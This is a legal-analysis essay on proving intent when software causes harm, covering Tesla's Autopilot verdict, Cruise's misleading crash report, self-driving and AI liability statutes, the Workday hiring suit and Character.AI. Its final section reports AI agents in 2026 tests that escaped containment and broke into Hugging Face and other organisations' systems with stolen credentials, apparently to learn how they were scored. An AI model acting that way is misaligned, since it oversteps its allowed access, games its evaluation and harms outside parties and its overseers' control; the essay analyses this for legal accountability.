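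In February 2026 the judge refused to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The case then went to a federal appeals court. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to throw out the verdict or limit the punitive award to three times the compensation, according to a Chinese news report, 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). That limit would be about $128 million if it were based on Tesla's share of the compensation, but $387 million if it also counted McGee's share, in which case the $200 million punitive award would stand.

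No jury has yet decided whether Tesla deliberately misled its customers. Bloom dismissed a claim of negligent misrepresentation because Benavides Leon and Angulo were bystanders who had not relied on anything Tesla told them. A driver's family can more easily argue that the driver relied on Tesla's statements. In California, relatives of a man whose Tesla hit a parked fire engine in 2023 sued over the name "Autopilot" and Musk's promises, and a judge let their claim of fraudulent misrepresentation proceed. Tesla settled on secret terms before trial, as IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) reported in September.

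### The data that Tesla said it did not have

For years the claimants in Miami could not establish what McGee's car had detected. Moments after the crash, the car sent Tesla a "snapshot" of data from its cameras and other systems and marked its own copy for deletion. Tesla told the claimants that it had never received the snapshot. *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, records that the data had been on Tesla's servers all along.

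*Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, by Thadani and Siddiqui, describes how the claimants got the data. They recovered the Autopilot computer from the Florida Highway Patrol and hired a hacker known for extracting data from damaged Teslas. Within minutes, he found the data snapshot and confirmation that Tesla had received it. He used the data to make a video of what the car had detected.

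The table lists the main evidence about the last seconds in chronological order. The car recorded the time of Autopilot's shutdown. The other times are estimates based on a steady speed of 62 mph, or about 91 feet a second.

| Event | Distance from the crash | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| An attentive driver could see the junction clearly | At least 1,000 feet | 11 seconds |
| Radar detected the parked Tahoe, according to the claimants | Over 350 feet | 3.8 seconds |
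| The video shows the car detecting a vehicle | About 170 feet | 1.9 seconds |
| Autopilot shut itself off with a visual alert | About 150 feet | 1.65 seconds |
| The video shows the car detecting a pedestrian | About 116 feet | 1.3 seconds |

Both sides relied on the video. Tesla's lawyer said it proved that McGee would have had time to react if he had been looking. The claimants pointed out that the software had detected the Tahoe and planned a path straight through it, without sounding an alarm or braking. Both points are correct and consistent with the verdict, which divided the fault. But the video could not show what anyone at Tesla had known or disregarded when designing the system, so the jury also needed the NTSB's warning, the reports of earlier crashes and the history of Tesla's decisions.

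Tesla's handling of the data raised a separate question of intent. A member of its Autopilot team testified that somebody at the company had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in its central database. Tesla said it had been clumsy but had not hidden anything. Bloom did not find enough evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but ordered the company to pay what the claimants had spent on recovering the data.

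She also decided that this episode could not support punitive damages, which required Tesla to have been reckless or worse in the conduct that caused the injuries. The majority in *Quoine* made the same distinction when it held that an email sent after the trades proved only what the programmer thought by then. Jurors may find this distinction hard to follow. Bloom let the claimants argue that Tesla's behaviour showed "consciousness of guilt" about the alleged defects, and one of their experts later told the press that the jury had awarded punitive damages because of a cover-up. If the expert was right, the award is weaker evidence of what Tesla knew before the crash.

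Data can also help the manufacturer. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports on a Tesla that crashed into a family's home in Texas, killing a grandmother. Investigators found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down. Without that record, nobody could have disproved a claim by the driver that the software was at fault.

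### Cruise and the report that left out the dragging

A driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel, such as Vasquez or McGee, who could be prosecuted. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and made the car pull out of traffic, dragging the woman about 20 feet along the road.

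There was no sign that anyone at Cruise had wanted or foreseen what the car did. An engineer had written a sensible instruction to clear the road after a minor collision, and the software followed it while a person was under the car. If a human driver had felt the impact and driven on in that situation, a court would have asked what the driver realised. Investigators could find out how the software had classified the collision, but the classification was a mistake and did not incriminate anyone.

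The criminal case was about the report Cruise sent to the federal road safety regulator the day after the crash. The report did not mention the dragging, although Cruise staff had already seen video of it. In November 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine under a deferred prosecution agreement, which allows a company to avoid conviction if it keeps to the terms. It had already agreed to pay the regulator $1.5 million for incomplete reporting. California had suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, partly because the company had misrepresented safety information.

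The federal offence requires an intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation. Investigators had ordinary evidence of intent, since they could compare what employees had watched and discussed with what they left out of the report. In January 2024, Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, blamed poor leadership and bad judgment and said the evidence did not establish that employees meant to mislead regulators. Ten months later, Cruise accepted the prosecutors' version. Companies sometimes admit things to avoid a trial, but Cruise's admission is stronger evidence of intent than the RealPage settlements, in which nobody admitted anything.

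### Britain moves responsibility from the driver to the company

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 removes the need to establish a driver's state of mind when a car drives itself. The government can authorise a car as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without a person monitoring it. The Act calls the person in the driving seat the "user-in-charge" and gives her immunity from prosecution for how the car drives while the system is on, so she commits no offence if it speeds or runs a red light.

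The person in charge must still be fit to drive and remains responsible for things like insurance and seat belts. If the car asks them to take over, their immunity ends when the time allowed to respond runs out. Vasquez would not have been immune under these rules, because Uber employed her to monitor the road, so the car was not driving itself as the Act defines it. A taxi with nobody in charge needs a licensed operator to oversee the journey.

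Each authorised car has an "authorised self-driving entity", a company that must make sure the car continues to drive safely and legally. If the car does not, the government can order the company to fix the problem, fine it, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The company does not become guilty of dangerous driving in the user's place, and nobody has to prove that it knew about the fault.

The company commits a criminal offence if it gives the authorities false or misleading safety information or withholds information it should have disclosed. A more serious offence can apply if the danger concerned kills or seriously injures somebody. Prosecutors do not have to prove an intent to deceive, but the company has a defence if it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. On Cruise's facts, this would be much easier to prosecute than the American offence, because whether employees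 meant to mislead anyone would mainly affect the sentence.

The threat of punishment seems reasonable here, because a company can tell the truth about the mistakes it has seen its software make, even though it cannot foresee every one. Companies may protect themselves by looking for fewer mistakes, so the Act also lets the authorities demand information and inspect premises.

British courts have not yet had to apply the immunity. In June 2025 the government brought forward permits for small pilot schemes of driverless taxis and buses to spring 2026. It planned to put the full Act into effect in the second half of 2027.

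### California's notices

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped an empty Waymo taxi after an illegal U-turn but could not write a ticket because there was no driver to receive it. From 1 July 2026, a state law passed in 2024, AB 1777, allows an officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic rule to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to its manufacturer. The manufacturer must report the notice to the Department of Motor Vehicles within 72 hours. The department decides how to respond and can restrict or suspend the company's permit.

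A notice is not a conviction and does not depend on anyone's intent, but it may help to prove a state of mind later. One illegal U-turn might surprise the manufacturer, but after ten notices about the same manoeuvre it can no longer say it didn't know. If an eleventh car hits someone, a claimant could use the notices as evidence of that knowledge, as the NTSB's recommendation was used in Miami.

### What the recorders leave out

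The event data recorder in an ordinary car keeps a few seconds of information, such as speed and braking. American regulators adopted a rule in December 2024 to lengthen the recorded period before a crash from five seconds to twenty. That would help to show whether a driver braked, but not whether a camera had detected a pedestrian. International rules for cars that drive themselves on motorways require a different record, which shows when the system was on, when it signalled the driver to take over and when the driver did so. This can establish who was supposed to be driving. Neither recorder has to keep the software's data about its surroundings, such as the changing labels that Uber's car gave Herzberg.

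Investigators usually have to get crash data from the manufacturer. The hacker who found McGee's snapshot told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened access to this data and that he could not extract it after a similar accident today.

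## Laws that bar the autonomy defence or drop the need for intent

Britain's law on self-driving cars avoids the question of what a driver was thinking. Legislatures have also passed broader laws. Some stop a company from blaming its software, while others let a claimant win by proving a harmful effect, a defect or carelessness, without having to prove intent.

### Blaming the software

In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-price ticket to travel to his grandmother's funeral and claim a discount afterwards. The advice was wrong, and the airline refused to pay. A Canadian tribunal understood the airline to be arguing, in effect, that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and awarded Moffatt $812.02. *AB 316* (2025), the California Senate Rules Committee's analysis of a bill to ban such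 arguments, cites the case but found no example of a defendant winning with one.

The bill became section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code and took effect on 1 January 2026. In a lawsuit over harm allegedly caused by an AI system, a defendant who developed, modified or used the system may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Two business groups had objected that courts might read this as excluding all evidence about the AI system, so the Senate amended the bill to clarify which defences remain available.

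Suppose a landlord in the Californian mountains uses an AI system to run the heating in a block of flats. One January night the system turns off the boiler to save money. A pipe freezes and bursts, and the water ruins a tenant's furniture.

| The landlord's argument | Does AB 316 allow it? |
|---|---|
| The system decided to do it by itself | No |
| The pipe had burst before the boiler went off | Yes, as evidence about causation |
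| Nobody could have expected the system to ignore its minimum temperature | Yes, as evidence about foreseeability |
| The installer connected the thermostat wrongly | Yes, as evidence of someone else's fault |

The foreseeability argument could bring back much of the autonomy defence that the statute bars, because it becomes more persuasive as systems become less predictable. The tenant's best reply is that everyone knows such systems can behave unexpectedly, so a careful landlord would have fitted a separate frost alarm.

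The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025) stresses that claimants must still prove every element of their claims. If she alleges that the landlord was trying to drive her out of the flat, she has to prove that he intended to, because AB 316 does not treat the system's decision as his intention. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

The Utah Legislature passed a similar rule in 2024 in *S.B. 149*. The current version, in the Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), applies only to statutes that the state's consumer protection division enforces. A business accused of breaking one of them cannot argue in its defence that generative AI made the unlawful statement, carried out the unlawful act or helped with it. The definition of generative AI covers only systems that simulate human conversation, so it would not include the heating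 system.

Utah's rule does not establish that a supplier acted knowingly either. The state's list of deceptive sales practices applies to suppliers who act knowingly or intentionally, so if a shop's chatbot invents a discount, the state may still have to show that somebody at the shop knew about it.

### Discrimination by purpose and by effect

American employment law has long allowed disparate impact claims, which do not require proof of intent. Such a claim succeeds if an apparently neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group and the employer cannot justify it. In a disparate treatment claim, by contrast, a worker or applicant must prove that the employer intentionally treated people worse because of a protected characteristic such as race, sex or age.

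Suppose 600 men and 400 women apply for jobs, and a screening program passes 300 of the men (50%) and 120 of the women (30%). The women's pass rate is 0.6 times the men's. Under guidelines that federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The program deducts points for gaps in a person's work history, and the women were more likely to have taken time off to look after children. When an expert reruns the program without that rule, keeping the total number of passes the same, 260 men (43%) and 160 women (40%) pass, a ratio of 0.92.

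The rerun is good evidence that the rule about gaps caused most of the difference. For a disparate impact claim, the women need to show a significant disparity and prove that a specific practice caused it. The employer can answer that the rule is related to the job and necessary for the business. The women can still win if they show that the employer refused to adopt a less harmful alternative that would have served its needs.

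To prove disparate treatment, the women would need evidence that somebody chose the rule in order to exclude them. Proof that the employer knew the rule would exclude them is not enough, so oblique intent does not suffice, although it would for murder in English law.

### Mobley v. Workday

The main test of these rules for AI is Derek Mobley's 2023 lawsuit against Workday, whose software many large employers use to handle job applications. Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's platform and never got one. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday rather than the employers.

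In her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024), Judge Rita Lin let Mobley's disparate impact claims against Workday proceed but dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination. Mobley had argued that Workday was aware of its tools' discriminatory effects, but Lin ruled that this awareness did not amount to intent. Mobley could ask to restore the dismissed claims if Workday's documents revealed a discriminatory purpose.

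Workday argued that it was only a software vendor, but the discrimination statutes also cover "any agent" of an employer, and employers had allegedly delegated to Workday the traditional job of rejecting candidates. Lin saw no reason to treat that job differently when software does it. The legal agent here is Workday the company, not its program. A company that sells spreadsheets would not be an agent if an employer used one to sort applicants by birth date, because the spreadsheet plays no part in choosing whom to hire.

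At the hearing, Lin had asked about a vendor whose tool secretly rejects everyone who attended a historically Black college. The vendor knows this, but the employers do not. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer could be sued for intentional discrimination only if it knew what was happening. Lin concluded that without agency liability, it appeared nobody would answer for intentional discrimination in that situation. Her solution works because somebody at the vendor has discriminatory intent. If a model had learned to reject those applicants without anybody noticing, only a disparate impact claim would be left.

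Lin also relied on the number of Mobley's rejections, which is enough for a complaint but would be weak evidence at trial, because only a comparison between groups can show discrimination. Dayton's BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) repeats the claimants' 2024 figures of more than 356 million applications through Workday and 27 million job offers, or about one offer for every thirteen applications. If every application had the same independent chance, a person who sent a hundred would have about a 1 in 2,700 chance of getting no offers. But among three million people who each sent a hundred, about 1,100 would get none. A person's applications are also not independent, since the same weak CV can fail everywhere.

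In the same court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Lin allowed applicants aged forty and over to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have joined. In March 2026 she held that applicants, as well as existing employees, can bring disparate impact claims over age. HR Dive (2026) notes that two federal appeals courts have held the opposite. Miller's *Workday must face nationwide discrimination claims over AI tools* (2026) reports that Lin then let nationwide claims under California's employment law go ahead. She refused Workday's request to appeal immediately on the age question, according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026).

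The claimants asked in September 2026 to bring their claims as a class action. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the group of older applicants. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the 15,000, and that the claimants' expert had no data on applicants' ages and gave no opinion on causation. Workday also says applicants reported the same rejection or silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

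This last point is a problem for the claimants, because a feature cannot have caused rejections at companies that never used it. But it does not settle the matter, because statements from rejected applicants cannot show how the success rates of older and younger applicants compare at companies that used the feature and at those that did not. The claimants no longer have to prove intent on Workday's part, but they must still prove what its software did. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

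### The federal retreat

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact enforcement low priority, and told the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) to review their pending cases. The EEOC had earlier supported Mobley, and Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reports that the agency had cited its own guidance on measuring the effects of AI, which it later deleted. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency is close to scrapping its decades-old hiring guidelines, the source of the 0.8 ratio.

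Applicants like Mobley can still sue, because Congress wrote disparate impact into the main employment discrimination statute in 1991 and the order could not repeal that law. But they sue without the help of the agency's investigators, which is a disadvantage when the evidence is inside a vendor's software.

### Texas requires intent

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, prohibits developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected group. A disparate impact alone is not enough to prove that intent. A separate ban on systems that infringe constitutional rights is even harder to enforce, because it applies only if infringing those rights was the developer's or deployer's sole intent.

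Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act. To win a case over the screening program, he would have to prove that somebody built or used it in order to exclude women. The ratio of 0.6 would help, but he would also need evidence of purpose, like the testimony of Coscia's programmer. An email asking for fewer women would be enough. Test records might also be enough if they showed that the vendor tried several rules and kept the one that removed the most women, with no other reason for preferring it. A manager who saw the ratio and kept the rule because it saved time would probably not be liable.

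The attorney general can demand information about a system's purpose, training data and known limitations, but must give the company sixty days to fix the problem before suing. A company that discovers a violation through its own testing also has a defence under the Act. This defence fits poorly with a ban that depends on intent, because testing a program seldom reveals why somebody built it.

### Defective software in Europe

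The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive makes the manufacturer's state of mind irrelevant to liability. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, although free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt. People can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data.

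If the block of flats were in Austria, the tenant could sue the company that made the heating software without showing what its engineers knew. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people can rightly expect, and a court must consider how any ability to keep learning affects that safety. She has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but several rules help her:

- If her claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and it presumes a defect if the manufacturer refuses.
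- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage.
- The court presumes causation if the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect.
- If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court presumes a defect, causation or both once she shows that they are likely.

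The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. The rule on complexity should help claimants most in countries where judges normally require near certainty in civil cases, and it may change little where claimants only have to show that something is more likely than not.

In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's breach of duty had caused an AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The Product Liability Directive protects only individuals, so a business that loses money because of somebody else's AI system still depends on national law.

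### Garcia and the design of a chatbot

An American judge applied similar ideas to a chatbot under existing law. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a fourteen-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of conversations with characters on the Character.AI app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's developer, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google. She argued that the company had made the characters seem human and offered them to children without adequate safeguards.

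In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed in May 2025. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of proper age checks, but not for claims about the ideas in the conversations. She allowed the negligence claim because Garcia had adequately alleged that releasing the app created a foreseeable risk of harm. Conway was not prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. She dismissed a claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress.

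Garcia therefore did not need to show that anyone wanted her son harmed, or that the company foresaw a particular conversation. General awareness of a danger can be enough in a claim about design, whereas Walters lost his defamation case partly because OpenAI's general awareness that ChatGPT makes mistakes did not amount to fault over one false statement. California's 2026 suit against OpenAI also relies on foreseeable harm. The Texas Act would have been much harder to use on Garcia's facts, because its ban on AI that encourages self-harm covers only systems intentionally aimed at doing so.

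The parties agreed to settle in January 2026 on undisclosed terms, so no jury decided whether the app was defective. Harm to children was also a reason for AB 316. In her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, refers to AI that had coaxed children into self-harm.

### Blame and care without intent

A vendor who penalises career gaps in order to exclude women is more blameworthy than one who never thought about the effect, but both programs produce the same ratio. American employment law reflects some of this difference in its remedies. Victims of intentional sex discrimination can claim compensatory and punitive damages, up to a cap, while those who prove only disparate impact can get lost pay and an order to change the practice. In the Miami jury's award against Tesla, the company's state of mind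 similarly mattered only to the punitive part. This seems sensible for software, because victims can get compensation without proving intent and nobody is punished on the basis of a statistic alone.

It is harder to protect careful companies under laws that don't require intent. Trump objected in his order that disparate impact rules push employers to consider race and sex so that their numbers look right. An employer with a good reason for its screening rule has a defence, but may spend years in court proving it. Strict liability for defective products is harsher, because care is no defence. The European directive excuses a manufacturer if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states may remove that defence.

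Connecticut's 2026 law on automated hiring, SB 5, is a useful compromise. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, an employer cannot use the technology as a defence to a discrimination complaint. But courts must consider any evidence of anti-bias testing, including how good and how recent it was, what it found and how the employer responded, according to Mondaq's *Connecticut passes legislation regulating the use of AI in employment decisions*. An employer can therefore show that it took care, and the applicant does not have to prove anyone's intent. In Texas, by contrast, an employer that never tests its program may be safer than one that does, because a test report is one of the few documents that could help to prove a discriminatory purpose.

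## AI agents and chatbots under criminal and computer-misuse law

Hacking laws generally require proof of intent, as does the Texas statute on AI. In July 2026 two leading AI companies disclosed that their systems had broken into other organisations' computers during tests, although nobody had told them to.

OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack. It had switched off safeguards that normally stop the models from attempting dangerous attacks, and relied on an isolated test environment to contain them. According to the research group METR, AI agents running on the models got out, and several hundred of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) write in *AI Gone Rogue* that Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and that OpenAI identified its own models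 as the cause only days later.

The news prompted Anthropic to check its own test records. It found that its Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations, two of which had not noticed. Anthropic blamed a setup mistake that left some test environments connected to the internet, although the models had been told they had no internet access. Meta has reported a similar intrusion by one of its models, according to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*.

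### Whose access is it?

The main American hacking statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. Under its broadest provision, a person commits a crime by intentionally accessing a computer without authorization and obtaining information. A prosecutor must therefore prove who accessed the computer, that the person lacked authorization, and that the access was intentional.

In *Amazon v. Perplexity* (2026), the Ninth Circuit considered who accesses a computer when a person uses an AI agent. Perplexity makes a web browser with an AI assistant that can shop for its user. If a customer logged in to Amazon asks it to reorder cat food, the assistant finds the product and pays. Amazon told Perplexity to stop and tried to block the assistant. In March 2026, a federal trial judge in California ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of customers' Amazon accounts. The judge relied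 on a 2016 case in which a rival social network needed permission from Facebook as well as from Facebook's users.

The appeals court vacated the order on 4 August. In *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, Wu quotes the judges' conclusion that it is "the user who 'accesses' Amazon's computers" with the assistant's help. The assistant ran in the browser on the customer's machine, and Perplexity's servers did not communicate directly with Amazon's. The judges worried that Amazon's reading of the statute could make customers accomplices to a federal crime for asking a program to shop. They left open whether a company with more control over its agent might itself be accessing a site's computers.

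Wu thinks the location of the software is a poor test, because many agents now run on their provider's servers. Under that test, two customers could order the same cat food through different agents, and only one provider would risk liability. He would instead ask whom the agent was acting for. A court would presume that an agent doing what its user asked shares the user's permission to access the platform, unless the platform showed that the provider had used the access for its own purposes.

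Under either test, OpenAI is much more likely than Perplexity to count as the party that gained access. Its agents were working on a task it had set, in its own test environment, with no customer involved. But nobody at OpenAI had directed them to Hugging Face. Wu's test distinguishes tasks done for the user from tasks done for the provider, and it is not obvious how it applies to an agent that pursues an assigned goal by a method nobody chose.

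### Authorization and intent

Lack of authorization is the easiest element to prove against OpenAI. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court asked whether a person was entitled to access the system or the part of it they used, whatever their purpose. It held that a police sergeant who broke department rules by looking up a license plate for money had not exceeded his authorized access, because he was entitled to use the database. OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials to enter private systems that Hugging Face had not given them access to.

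Intent is the difficult element. Above the Law's *OpenAI's New Model Hacked A Website On Its Own* argues that the models were plainly trying to enter Hugging Face's systems, and cites Gervais and Nay's view that the law uses intent functionally. Even if a court accepted this, it would need a rule attributing the models' purpose to OpenAI, and American criminal law has no such rule for software. The models themselves cannot be defendants, because the statute applies to people and organisations.

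Prosecutors therefore have to look for a person who intended the access. Knowing about it may not be enough, because in 1986 Congress changed the wording of the law from "knowingly" accessing a computer to "intentionally" doing so, partly to protect anyone who opened somebody else's files by mistake. In August 2026 the Independent Tribune reported that no court had yet decided how to determine intent when a program causes an intrusion.

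### Four routes to a human or corporate defendant

Suppose a student asks an AI agent for help with an exam, and the agent breaks into her lecturer's account and copies the questions. If she told it to break in, she intended the access and the agent was her tool. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) treats this as the simplest case. If she asked only for revision notes, she committed no crime, no matter how purposefully the agent behaved.

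In a harder case between these two, the student might ask for the actual questions and add that she doesn't want to know how the agent gets them. Alston & Bird suggests that courts could apply wilful blindness to someone who gives a capable agent a broad task and deliberately avoids asking about its methods, which could satisfy a requirement of knowledge. A jury would still have to find that she meant the agent to get in without permission, though her request for the questions would be good evidence of that.

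An argument that OpenAI is liable based on direct intent fails on the facts now public, because its staff wanted the agents to hack targets inside the test and had tried to keep the agents there.

A second route treats the agents as innocent instruments. In *R v Michael* (1840), an English mother who wanted her baby dead gave its nurse laudanum, an opiate, and said it was medicine. The nurse left it on the mantelpiece, and the nurse's five-year-old son gave the baby a fatal dose. The mother was guilty of murder, although the baby did not die the way she had planned. Federal law similarly punishes anyone who wilfully causes another to do a criminal act.

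This rule would suit a hacker whose agent reaches the chosen victim by an unexpected path. It fails against OpenAI because it does not supply intent. The rule lets a court treat the boy's act as the mother's, but she already intended to kill, and no evidence has emerged that anyone at OpenAI wanted the agents inside Hugging Face's systems.

Under *respondeat superior*, OpenAI would be guilty if any of its employees committed the crime, because the tests were part of their work and benefited the company. An engineer who restarted a test believing that the agents could no longer get out would not have committed it. An engineer who saw agents entering outsiders' systems and let them continue because the results were interesting would be at much greater risk of conviction, although his lawyers would argue that he tolerated the intrusions without intending them. The First Circuit allowed the knowledge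 of several employees to be added together in *Bank of New England*, but doing so here would not establish an intention that none of them had.

The remaining possibility is recklessness, under a provision of the CFAA that applies to a person who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and, as a result, recklessly causes damage. Cohen and colleagues argue that OpenAI might fall under this provision because it switched off safeguards, told a highly capable model to exploit software flaws and left one restricted link to the outside. Hugging Face had to rebuild parts of its system, so there was damage.

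The argument has a gap because that provision requires intentional access, even when the damage is only reckless. Cohen and colleagues rely on *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which an appeals court upheld the conviction of a student whose self-copying program had spread across university, government and military computers. Robert Morris had not meant to crash them, but he had written the program to enter computers without permission. They also cite a 2021 civil case in which a court found that a car owner had adequately alleged intent after Porsche's remote software update caused unintended damage. Porsche had chosen to send the update to the car. In both cases somebody intended the access and misjudged the consequences, whereas OpenAI's staff apparently did not intend the access.

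A prosecutor could try to fill the gap by combining the agents' deliberate access with the company's recklessness. This is the best argument for using Gervais and Nay's theory in a hacking case, but it would be a bold reading of a criminal statute. In *Perplexity*, according to Wu, the judges said they would resolve any ambiguity in the CFAA against liability.

Whether OpenAI was reckless at all is also open to dispute. Above the Law compares the test to a crash test, where nobody thinks it criminal to remove the brakes. It points out that AI companies normally switch off safeguards to measure what a model can do. The comparison is fair as long as the model stays inside the test environment, but it would be less convincing if earlier models had got out and the engineers had known.

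Anthropic has a better defence against a charge of recklessness, because its staff seem to have believed that the test environments had no connection to the internet. Anthropic did hold records of the intrusions before it read them, but leaving records unread is not wilful blindness under *Global-Tech* if the company does not suspect what they contain. A company that stopped reading its test records after July 2026 would find it much harder to argue that it suspected nothing.

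Cohen and colleagues advise companies to document every decision to reduce safeguards, including the risks they considered and who approved it. Such a record could defeat a charge of recklessness, but it would also give prosecutors the name of the person who accepted the risk.

### The June executive order

On 2 June 2026, a month before the attack, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Cohen and colleagues quote its instruction to the Attorney General to "prioritize the enforcement" of the CFAA against anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer without authorization". The instruction also covers people who use AI agents to take data unlawfully, if somebody then uses the data for a criminal or unlawful purpose.

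The order makes an investigation more likely but does not make a conviction much easier, because a president cannot change the elements of a crime by executive order and prosecutors still have to prove intent. The order's wording also fits the student who orders a break-in better than it fits OpenAI, since someone who "utilizes" AI to gain illegal access has normally chosen to do so. Above the Law adds that OpenAI's agents did not use what they took for any further crime.

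Victims can also sue under the CFAA, but they must prove a violation, with the same mental element, on the balance of probabilities. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said in August that he had no plans to sue. A negligence claim would be simpler because it does not depend on anyone's intent.

### Two days in July

California's computer-crime law is broader than the federal statute because it covers causing access to a computer, as well as gaining access directly, without permission, and because it requires knowledge rather than intent.

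Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit, relied on that law when it sued OpenAI on 29 September 2026. LASST alleges that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). It also cites AB 316 to stop OpenAI from arguing that the agents caused the harm autonomously.

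The table gives the dates LASST alleges, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Much of LASST's account comes from reports that OpenAI and METR published in August.

| Date in 2026 | Alleged event |
|---|---|
| By 26 May | Agents reach the internet from the test environment |
| 26 June | Agents take control of a software tool inside that environment |
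| 5 July | OpenAI takes the compromised tool offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests |
| 10–11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |

The case could depend on what the people who restarted the tests on 7 July knew. If they thought they had fixed an ordinary security fault, they may have been careless. If they knew that agents had taken over the tool and used it to reach the internet, they resumed the tests after a clear warning. LASST would still have to show that, because of this warning, they knew the agents would enter other people's computers.

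OpenAI says it did not know it had lost control until Hugging Face told it. That could be true even if employees already knew something was wrong with the tool, because they may not have realised that agents were attacking anyone outside the company. The messages and work logs from those two days should show whether OpenAI's account is right.

OpenAI calls the lawsuit "completely without merit". LASST may have trouble showing that it is entitled to sue. It has to show an injury of its own, and for that it relies on the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing people about the incident. If a judge rejects that argument, the case could end without a ruling on what OpenAI knew.

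### Why earlier incidents matter more than the agents' intent

The agents' reasoning is of limited use to claimants. Bot Mutiny reports that LASST quotes passages in which some agents recognised that they were acting outside the test's limits. These passages could help prove that the intrusion was deliberate on the agents' side, but they do not show what any employee wanted or expected, unless an employee read them at the time.

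Evidence that a person knew of an earlier escape is much more useful to a prosecutor. Marjorie Knoller's lawyers could not present her dogs' attack as a complete surprise, because there had been about thirty earlier incidents. Alston & Bird similarly says a prosecutor's hardest case is one in which an AI agent does something that neither its developer nor its operator anticipated, assuming no similar incidents have happened before. Ignored warnings or disabled safety controls could change the result.

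Evidence of an earlier escape supports different claims depending on how much OpenAI knew. If the company knew about the escape, another one was foreseeable, which helps to prove negligence. The evidence supports recklessness if managers also understood that another escape was likely to hurt outsiders and continued anyway. To prove that OpenAI knowingly caused the access, a claimant would need to show that the company was almost certain what the agents would do.

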